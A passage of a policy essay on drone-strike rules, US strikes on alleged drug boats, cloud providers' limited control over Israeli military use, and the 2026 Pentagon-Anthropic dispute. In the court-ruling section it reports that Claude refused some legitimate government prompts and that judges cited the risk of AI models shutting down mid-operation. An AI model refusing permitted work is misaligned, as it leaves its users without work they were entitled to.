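Obama's rules covered only places outside "areas of active hostilities", a policy label the government could apply as it saw fit. About a year after adopting the rules, his administration began a large campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and decided that the rules did not apply there. It later exempted parts of Libya too, according to Just Security's *The Biden Drone Playbook*. By the time of Biden's rules, only Iraq and Syria were exempt (Kokotakis 2023, *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*).

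Self-defense strikes could bypass the rules without any such decision. In Somalia, American forces worked alongside local troops, and strikes to protect those troops did not have to meet Obama's standards. The Pentagon used this category broadly. One former official told Just Security, "Collective self-defense is really close air support without authorization."

Strikes justified as self-defense also expanded whom the United States was fighting. The legal basis for most drone strikes is a 2001 law that authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. At first the Obama administration targeted only a handful of members of al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, who also belonged to al-Qaeda. After the Pentagon had regularly attacked the group's ordinary fighters under a self-defense exception, the administration widened the rule, deciding that the 2001 law covered all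 of al-Shabaab. PBS's *Targeted Killings* quotes a warning that the further such operations moved from al-Qaeda, "the harder it is to squeeze" them into the law.

These changes meet one test of a deliberate revision, because a president has the authority to rewrite executive policy, but they do worse on openness. Obama described his policy in a speech, but the public could read the full rules only after the American Civil Liberties Union and the *New York Times* sued. The Obama, Trump and Biden rules were released in 2016, 2021 and 2023 respectively, according to the ACLU's *Biden Administration's Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (2023). By the time anyone outside the government could check a strike against Trump's rules, they had been in force for more than three years and Biden had already suspended them.

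Obama's rules still seem to have made a difference. According to Just Security, outside groups generally recorded falling civilian casualties where they applied. But a rule that one president can adopt alone does little to constrain the next. In February 2025 Trump, back in office, again let commanders order airstrikes with less oversight and against a wider range of people. L'Orient Today's *Trump quietly rolls back restrictions for US military airstrikes* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the change into effect while meeting commanders responsible for Africa. This returned to the 2017 approach, although it was unclear which earlier safeguards remained. Within two weeks Hegseth had also fired three senior military lawyers, whom he described as "roadblocks".

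### Reliance on killing over capture

All three sets of rules state a preference for capturing suspects, but captures were rare, according to a leaked Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia. Obama had rejected Bush's harsh interrogations and barred new prisoners from the Guantánamo Bay detention camp, so a captured suspect became a legal and political problem. John Rizzo, a former CIA lawyer, thought the connection between these restrictions and the killings was "unmistakable", though officials never said that they were killing people because they could not interrogate them.

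The CIA reorganized itself around the strikes. Its Counterterrorism Center grew from 300 employees before the September 11 attacks to 2,000, and finding militants became the agency's main task. An account hosted by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from airstrikes, concludes that the United States "has come to depend" on drone killing. This somewhat overstates the evidence. Staff, budgets and the lack of an alternative make it harder to stop, but strikes in Pakistan fell after 2010, and Biden later cut back operations in most countries. The government could use drones much less while keeping the authority to use them.

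### Counting the dead

The government published almost nothing for years, so the best-known figures come from groups that compiled press reports and other accounts. These groups include the New America Foundation, a think tank, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose data Airwars now hosts. Airwars' *The Bush Years* covers CIA strikes in Pakistan up to January 2009, and Banka and Quinn collect several of the other counts.

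| President and place | Who counted | Strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, Pakistan | Airwars | 51 | 410–595 | 167–332 |
| Bush, Pakistan | New America | 48 | 399–540 | – |
| Obama, Pakistan | New America | 353 | 1,934–3,094 | 129–162 |
| Obama, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 563 | – | – |
| Obama, Pakistan, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere | US government | – | Up to 3,100 | – |

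The researchers mostly agree on the number of strikes but disagree more about who died. Civilians made up roughly 40% to 55% of the dead under Bush by Airwars's figures, and 5% to 7% in Pakistan under Obama by New America's. Some of this gap probably reflects a real improvement, but the two groups used different methods, so the figures don't establish an eightfold gain. Signature strikes, which target people whose identities are unknown, make the problem worse because whether a dead man is counted as a civilian may depend on what the counter assumes about unidentified men.

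Comparing figures within one data set is safer. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* shows that reported civilian deaths in Pakistan fell from 62–103 in the first half of 2011 to 3–24 in the first half of 2012. But the 2011 figures include one attack on a tribal gathering that killed at least 42 people, and there were fewer strikes in 2012.

### Did drones spare civilians?

Defenders of the program argue that drones can distinguish targets from civilians better than the alternatives. Unlike a crew firing a missile from a distant ship, drone operators can watch a house for hours and wait until the children leave. Ground raids endanger soldiers and can turn into gunfights with neighbors nearby. An earlier method, the car bomb, killed 80 people and wounded 200 in Lebanon in 1985. Banka and Quinn, who take no position on whether the drone killings were right, accept that claims of unusual precision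 had some basis in fact.

A precise weapon still kills the wrong people if the intelligence is wrong. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous" even as early reports suggested civilian deaths. Military investigators later found chronic problems with confirmation bias and with the resources for checking whether targets were civilians, according to Just Security. The near-certainty standard did not apply in the area of the strike, so the case is stronger evidence about the limits of precision than about the rules in the table.

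The comparison with other weapons also assumes that the government would have attacked anyway. Suppose an older type of missile attack kills ten bystanders and is so hard to carry out that a president orders only two a year. If a drone strike kills one bystander but the president orders 50 a year, drones are ten times safer per strike but kill 50 bystanders a year instead of 20. Bush's and Obama's records fit this pattern in one respect, because the number of strikes rose steeply once they became easy to carry out. Casualty counts cannot show whether the additional strikes prevented enough deaths to justify the harm they caused.

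### The strikes on alleged drug boats

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government said were carrying drugs. *Timeline of US Strikes Against Alleged Drug Boats* (Doherty, 2025), which has been updated since publication, had recorded 67 strikes and 223 deaths by late August 2026. By December 1, 2026, the military had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). This death toll is roughly half that of CIA drone strikes in Pakistan under Bush.

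In a notice to Congress in October 2025, the administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had labeled terrorist organizations, and that suspected smugglers were "unlawful combatants". The laws of war let soldiers kill enemy fighters without a trial, even when those fighters pose no immediate danger, so if the administration is right, the military may kill suspected smugglers on the same basis. Supporters also point out that drug overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

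Critics argue that smuggling is a crime rather than an armed attack, and that calling a cartel a terrorist organization does not put the country at war with it. Congress has not authorized force against the cartels, and the 2001 law concerns the September 11 attacks. Without an armed conflict, the rules for police apply. Human Rights Watch explained in 2017 that those rules allow lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. Even the Justice Department's loose definition of "imminent" concerned violent attacks, so it would not cover a boat loaded with cocaine.

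On one reading, two decades of drone policy made the boat strikes possible. Earlier presidents had claimed to be at war with groups that had no army or territory of their own, and had decided largely in secret which groups those were. Trump's 2017 rules made membership in a group matter more than what a target was about to do. The public had long been used to hearing that the government had killed people on a list. A lawyer defending the boat strikes could reuse much of the earlier argument, replacing "al-Qaeda" with "cartel".

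The other reading is that new leaders broke openly with what came before. Trump announced the first boat strike himself and released a video of it, so the strikes were never quasi-secret. They also contradicted Obama's guidance, which ruled out killing "as a substitute for prosecuting a terrorist suspect", and White House rules under Biden, which had a similar ban. The Coast Guard had spent decades stopping smugglers' boats and handing the crews over for trial, so prosecution was clearly feasible.

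The evidence suggests that both legal precedent and the leaders' choice contributed to the decision to strike smugglers' boats, but that the choice mattered more. The precedents had existed for years under Bush, Obama, Biden and Trump himself in his first term, and none of these presidents had used drone strikes against smugglers, so the precedents alone were not enough. They probably did make the decision easier to defend, and evidence that the government's lawyers relied on the earlier drone opinions would strengthen that view. Dependence on drones explains little here, because the government already had another way to stop the boats.

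The boat strikes are a poor example of norm erosion, because Trump openly decided on them and gave reasons in public. Whether they were a deliberate revision depends on whether a president may declare a war on smugglers without Congress. In 2023, the ACLU objected to Biden's drone rules on the same grounds, that only Congress can authorize the use of force abroad.

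## Cloud contracts: how suppliers lose sight of use and the power to stop it

The rules on drone strikes were limits a government set for itself. When a government rents computing from a company, the company's terms of service add limits that the government did not write and may not want. The company often cannot tell whether the government is following them.

### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider sells storage and processing that customers can use for almost anything. The same data center can hold a hospital's chest scans, a broadcaster's archive and a spy agency's recordings, and the provider sees only the size of the files. Its billing system records how much each customer stores, in which country, and which extra services they use, such as automatic translation. A customer with thousands of terabytes of audio and a large translation bill could be a surveillance agency or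 a company that records its customer service calls.

A cloud provider could find out how a customer uses its service by opening the customer's files, but providers promise not to do that, and hospitals and banks would be unlikely to hand over their records without that promise. Customers can also encrypt their files with keys the provider does not hold.

Suppliers can see even less of some uses. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry does on other companies' clouds. A provider that sells through a reseller may know little about the reseller's customers.

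Secrecy rules can also prevent employees from sharing what they know with their own company. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes internal plans for a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances. They would train with Israeli security agencies and receive information they could not share with Google. If these employees learned of a breach, they might be unable to tell their managers.

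A supplier can enforce a limit on products more easily than a limit on purposes. Google can check its own sales records to see whether it has sold an army AI tools, but to enforce a ban on using those tools for surveillance, it would have to know what the army does with them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet its contract with Israel, recommended a limit on products, withholding AI and machine learning from the Israeli military. By 2022, according to The Intercept, Google had made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defense ministry.

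### Google's pledges after Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied software and engineering help. Employees learned of the work through internal mailing lists, and in the spring of 2018 thousands of them signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google said its software was only for non-offensive uses, but in June it announced it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

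Days later, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to pursue weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, or anything whose purpose conflicted with international law and human rights.

Google's employees could easily find out about Maven because the company's own engineers were working on it and could tell their colleagues. Executives could end Google's involvement by letting the contract run out. The immediate cost was modest, reportedly about $15 million a year, although leaked emails showed that Google had hoped for as much as $250 million. The Pentagon carried on without Google, so Google's limit on what it would build had little effect on what the Pentagon could obtain. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) mentions that Palantir's version of Maven has since been used in the war against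 Iran.

The pledges also covered less than a casual reader might think. Reporters asked Google how its work with Israeli weapons manufacturers fitted its claims about military use. A spokesperson answered that Google would not "design or deploy" AI as a weapon or use it for mass surveillance, according to a statement reproduced by BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records. On a literal reading, Google keeps this promise even if an arms maker designs a missile on its computers, because Google itself has not designed or deployed the missile.

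In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In the new version, it promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives wrote in a blog post that companies and governments in democracies should work together amid a global competition for leadership in AI. Google had the authority to change its own principles, published the new text and gave reasons, so the change largely passes the tests for a deliberate revision. It does less well on openness, because the executives did not say in the post which pledges had been removed, and readers had to compare the old and new versions to find out.

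That spring, the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, recommended that shareholders reject an independent audit of how the company assessed customers' use of its products for surveillance and military purposes. The board cited the AI principles as one reason no further oversight was necessary, according to The Intercept, although the principles no longer contained the pledges most relevant to such an audit.

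### Project Nimbus

When Google dropped its pledges, it had already spent almost four years under a contract that gave it little power to enforce them. That contract, Project Nimbus, is a $1.2 billion deal that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military.

Google knew that its Project Nimbus contract with Israel would give it little control over how its cloud service was used. In December 2020 a company lawyer told executives that winning would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses. The following month, a confidential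 risk assessment predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the service. Customers could use it for any purpose that did not break the law applying to them, which left Google's own policy little to forbid. The Pentagon later sought a similar term from suppliers of AI models.

Google would also find it difficult to leave. After it won the contract, its staff noted in a second report that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away". When reporters asked a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry whether the company could ever terminate the service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." If foreign investigators asked for data, Google would have to notify Israel and resist the request. Google's staff warned that doing so might breach international legal orders.

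Israel had an understandable reason for such terms. A government that moves its ministries onto foreign companies' computers needs to know that those companies won't cut off service after a boycott campaign. But the same guarantee covers an intelligence agency's surveillance files as well as a tax office's records, so a supplier that agrees to it gives up its main means of stopping surveillance that relies on its services.

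Amazon has mostly stayed silent, while Google says that the Nimbus contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Google has also repeatedly said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, but a 63-page overview on Israel's public contracting website contradicts this. The overview states that the only terms that apply to the cloud services are the "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel's finance ministry told The Intercept are confidential. A related document rules out "permitted use" rules for products in the Nimbus online marketplace, where Israeli agencies can get other companies' software.

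Google's second claim could be literally true. A contract can allow uses it is not mainly "directed at", and Google's internal reports mention a separate contract for classified work, code-named Natrolite. Google did not answer questions about its part in that contract. The ministries may also have accepted the acceptable use policy, but Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would violate it and seem to have read it mainly as a ban on harmful content such as computer viruses. While the adjusted terms stay secret, outsiders cannot check whether Google kept any real power to refuse a use.

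The employees best placed to notice a breach of the Nimbus contract would be those with security clearances, who may not be free to report it. Suspending the service would probably start a legal fight under Israeli jurisdiction. Neither company is known to have tried this, so the cost is unknown. Google had estimated that its Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies. This is an average of $660 million a year, far more than it had hoped to earn from Maven. Staff protest also had less effect than in 2018. After sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google fired about 50 employees and kept the contract.

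### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft did not win the Nimbus contract but kept serving Israel's defense ministry under its standard commercial terms, which prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, who led Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reports that Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area for it within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This let the unit store the calls of millions of Palestinians, when its own servers had room only for those of tens of thousands it considered suspects. Its staff spoke of storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 Microsoft's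 servers in the Netherlands reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although some of it may have belonged to other units.

The shortage of space had acted as a limit, because a unit that can store only some calls has to decide whose to keep. San Diego's first streetlight cameras were similarly limited by their inability to recognize faces. Intelligence sources said that the larger archive had helped to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that officers in the West Bank searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason. Several sources also said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

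After employees and journalists raised concerns about Microsoft's work for the Israeli military, the company carried out its first review with help from an outside firm, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

The joint investigation, published on August 6, drew on 11 sources and leaked Microsoft documents. The Israeli military responded that Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. On August 15 Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On September 25 Microsoft told employees it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit was using.

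*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to employees from Microsoft's president, says the investigators reached this result without opening any of the ministry's files. They examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. These records showed that the ministry had used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

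Privacy explains only part of why Microsoft missed the problem in May. It must already have had billing records for the Dutch storage, and both reviews relied on internal evidence. But by August the investigators had a specific claim to check, about a named unit, a country and a type of file. The first review had also concentrated on whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, which billing records could hardly show.

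Some people at Microsoft may have known more than its leaders did. One intelligence source said executives at its Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the project was, but could easily have guessed once they heard that the unit was running out of room for audio files. Microsoft says it was unaware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that in spring 2026 the company sent a team to Israel to examine, among other things, whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, then left, as did several managers in its governance department. The public evidence does not show whether anyone deliberately hid the surveillance or the information just never reached headquarters.

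### Where the recordings went

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, without waiting for the second review. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

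Changing cloud providers is often slow, but audio files are easier to move than software that relies on one provider's features. Israeli intelligence was also already familiar with Amazon's cloud. Sources in earlier +972 Magazine reporting, excerpted by BHRRC, valued it because it could hold information "on everyone" without running out of space.

The customer had probably moved its files elsewhere by the time Microsoft disabled the services. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but there is no evidence that the surveillance stopped. The recordings may have gone to Amazon, which under Nimbus reportedly has much less freedom than Microsoft to refuse Israel's government.

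Microsoft lost business after enforcing the limit. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Globes reports that by May 2026, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Enforcement was only part of the cause, because Israel had been encouraging public bodies to move to the Nimbus companies since 2021. The ministry still used Windows and Office, and both sides reportedly wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

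Doing nothing might also have been expensive for Microsoft. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* describes concern at the company that other Israeli bodies were secretly breaking its terms, which could expose it to lawsuits and fines in Europe. Israel's justice ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Google and Amazon, by contrast, had agreed to build data centers inside Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Because Microsoft also faced employee protests, investor pressure and legal risk, its decision doesn't show that a company will enforce a limit on principle alone.

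### Microsoft's changes in 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft published its final account of the investigation, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The summary reports that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September and lists five areas for improvement, including stricter review before Microsoft signs national security contracts, closer attention to employees' security clearances, and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

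Review before signing is probably the most valuable of these changes, since Nimbus shows how little a supplier can do later if it has accepted bad terms. The reporting channel could also help, because employees may recognize a project that executives know only as a budget item. But none of the changes would let Microsoft see what a customer stores.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes Microsoft for not addressing whether the recordings informed targeting decisions in Gaza and for setting no deadlines for its improvements. It also argues that Microsoft may have discouraged employees from reporting problems by firing four who had taken part in protests. In 2025, more than 26% of shareholder votes supported a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft detects misuse by customers. Shareholders will vote on the proposal again on December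 8, 2026.

Another objection is that companies should not have this power at all. Lawfare, a legal publication, observed that Microsoft's decision shows private companies may use "kill switches" to limit a state's surveillance. Microsoft is not elected, and a company that can interrupt unlawful surveillance can also interrupt an investigation that would save lives. But the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded could not vote for or against the government that recorded them, so a supplier's refusal was one of the few checks available.

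Microsoft could still enforce its limit after years of use. The unit had reportedly been storing calls on Azure since 2022, and Microsoft's first review had found no breach, but the company cut off services 50 days after the article appeared. Its terms still banned mass surveillance, and it had the power to suspend service. It lacked the facts until journalists obtained them from leaked documents and from people willing to talk. If similar reporting exposed a misuse of Nimbus, Google and Amazon would have the facts but, under the reported terms, might have no right to act on them.

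## Military AI contracts and the demand for any lawful use

Under Project Nimbus, Google agreed to let Israeli agencies use its cloud for almost anything the law allowed. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its officials to put a similar term, an "any lawful use" clause, into every contract for AI services. The clause lets a customer use a product for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, would accept the clause only with two exceptions. The Pentagon then banned Anthropic's products as a risk to national security.

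### How AI suppliers loosened their limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. The Intercept reported that month that OpenAI had rewritten the policy without that phrase. OpenAI kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons, and said that some national security work fit its mission. The old ban was broad enough that it might have stopped an army hospital from summarizing patients' notes. But OpenAI presented the new policy mainly as a clearer version of the old one, so readers had to compare the two to notice what it had removed. Readers of Google's AI principles had to do the same when Google revised them a year later.

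Anthropic relaxed its rules for American intelligence and defense agencies, which had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick out a target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack and fire without human approval.

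Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and a monitoring tool on Claude Gov recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read. Once the military installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off. Microsoft could at least disable Unit 8200's storage after journalists exposed the surveillance.

Other suppliers gave up more. OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly agreed to exempt the Pentagon from the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Some of those guardrails make little sense for soldiers. A bomb disposal team, for instance, needs a chatbot that will explain how a bomb works. But each supplier that agreed made it look more unusual for another to refuse. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never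 raised the same concerns.

### From contract to ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits on use and did not treat them as a danger. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

The disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth directed that any contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael,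 exchanged draft wording until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Michael imagined that a guardrail or refusal might shut down the software during the next raid. He told Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". Apparently in the same incident, Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use it had asked about.

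On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He made two threats that were hard to reconcile. He would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, treating the company as a danger to national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, treating it as essential.

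Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

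### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier who might tamper with government systems, such as a foreign manufacturer that hides malicious code in its equipment. Anthropic had to go to two courts because the newer law requires every challenge to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). It challenged the use of the older law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, before a trial judge in California.

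| | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **Which court ruled** | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
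| **Outcome** | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but ruled that it had no grounds for labeling Anthropic a security risk. The official justification was a four-page memo by Michael warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later stopped defending this point, because nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to installed models, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin concluded that section 3252 deals with covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly.

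Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's other conduct did not suggest a real fear of sabotage either. It kept negotiating after the designation, and in the spring the NSA reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the ban. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

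The appeals court, which ruled only on the 2018 law, gave more weight to how Claude behaves. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The disagreement over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

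The majority rejected the speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, as any buyer might exclude a seller, and not for supporting AI regulation. It also found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The two courts disagree less about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic cannot access or change a model once it is installed, but the model's training may still lead it to refuse a request. The Pentagon tests each new model before installing it, which should catch many refusals but may miss one in a situation the testers never considered. Any company's model could refuse in this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than other models. The risk is therefore a good reason to keep a backup, but a weaker reason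 to single out Anthropic.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). Her dissent centred on whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary although Congress had described different threats when it wrote the law. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. A supplier who insists on a contract term cannot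 easily tell whether officials will treat this as a negotiating position or a security risk.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

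### How hard Claude was to replace

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorized for classified work. Michael acknowledged that it had become "deeply embedded", partly because Anthropic had sent engineers to work alongside its customers and other AI companies had pursued such business less aggressively.

Soon after the ban, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, and found many of them reluctant to give Claude up, according to its article in the Air Force Times. One official said staff were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the data searches that Claude had done. Others delayed the change, including a federal agency's technology chief who was betting on a settlement before the deadline. The military also kept using Claude in the war with Iran after blacklisting its maker.

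Removing Claude from the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and targeting weapons, would require the company to connect another model and rebuild parts of the software. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the system's prompts and *workflows* (series of automated tasks). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

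The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, until the start of September, to replace Anthropic's tools. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It missed the deadline. On September 11, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Anthropic's models. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved Maven's intelligence analysis to other models.

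The move took about seven months, longer than planned but much less than 12 to 18 months. Staff who liked Claude may have exaggerated how hard it would be to replace, as some cloud customers may do with their providers. Saunders's figure may also have been right for an ordinary replacement, since the Pentagon fast-tracked this one. The completion date also doesn't show how well the new models work or what the staff lost in the meantime.

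The Pentagon ended its dependence on Anthropic by shifting it to several other suppliers of similar AI models. It probably could not have given up AI models altogether in seven months. Like the hospital that can choose among five scan-reading programs, it can now more easily resist any one supplier's terms.

### The terms the replacements accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after people inside and outside the company heavily criticized its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just won Anthropic's business. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI,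 resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got".

OpenAI's added limits restrict the Pentagon only to the extent that they go beyond the law. A promise not to spy on Americans illegally adds nothing to an "any lawful use" clause, which already excludes illegal uses, but a ban on building profiles of millions of people from legally purchased data would be a substantial new restriction.

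The Pentagon also brought xAI into its classified systems and sought to add Google. Michael said he wanted to give all the suppliers "the same exact terms", which would prevent any one of them from imposing a stricter rule. Hegseth's January directive has a similar effect because it applies to every contract for AI services. A company that wants its own limit now has to ask for an exception, and the Pentagon can turn to rivals that have not asked for one.

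### Who should decide

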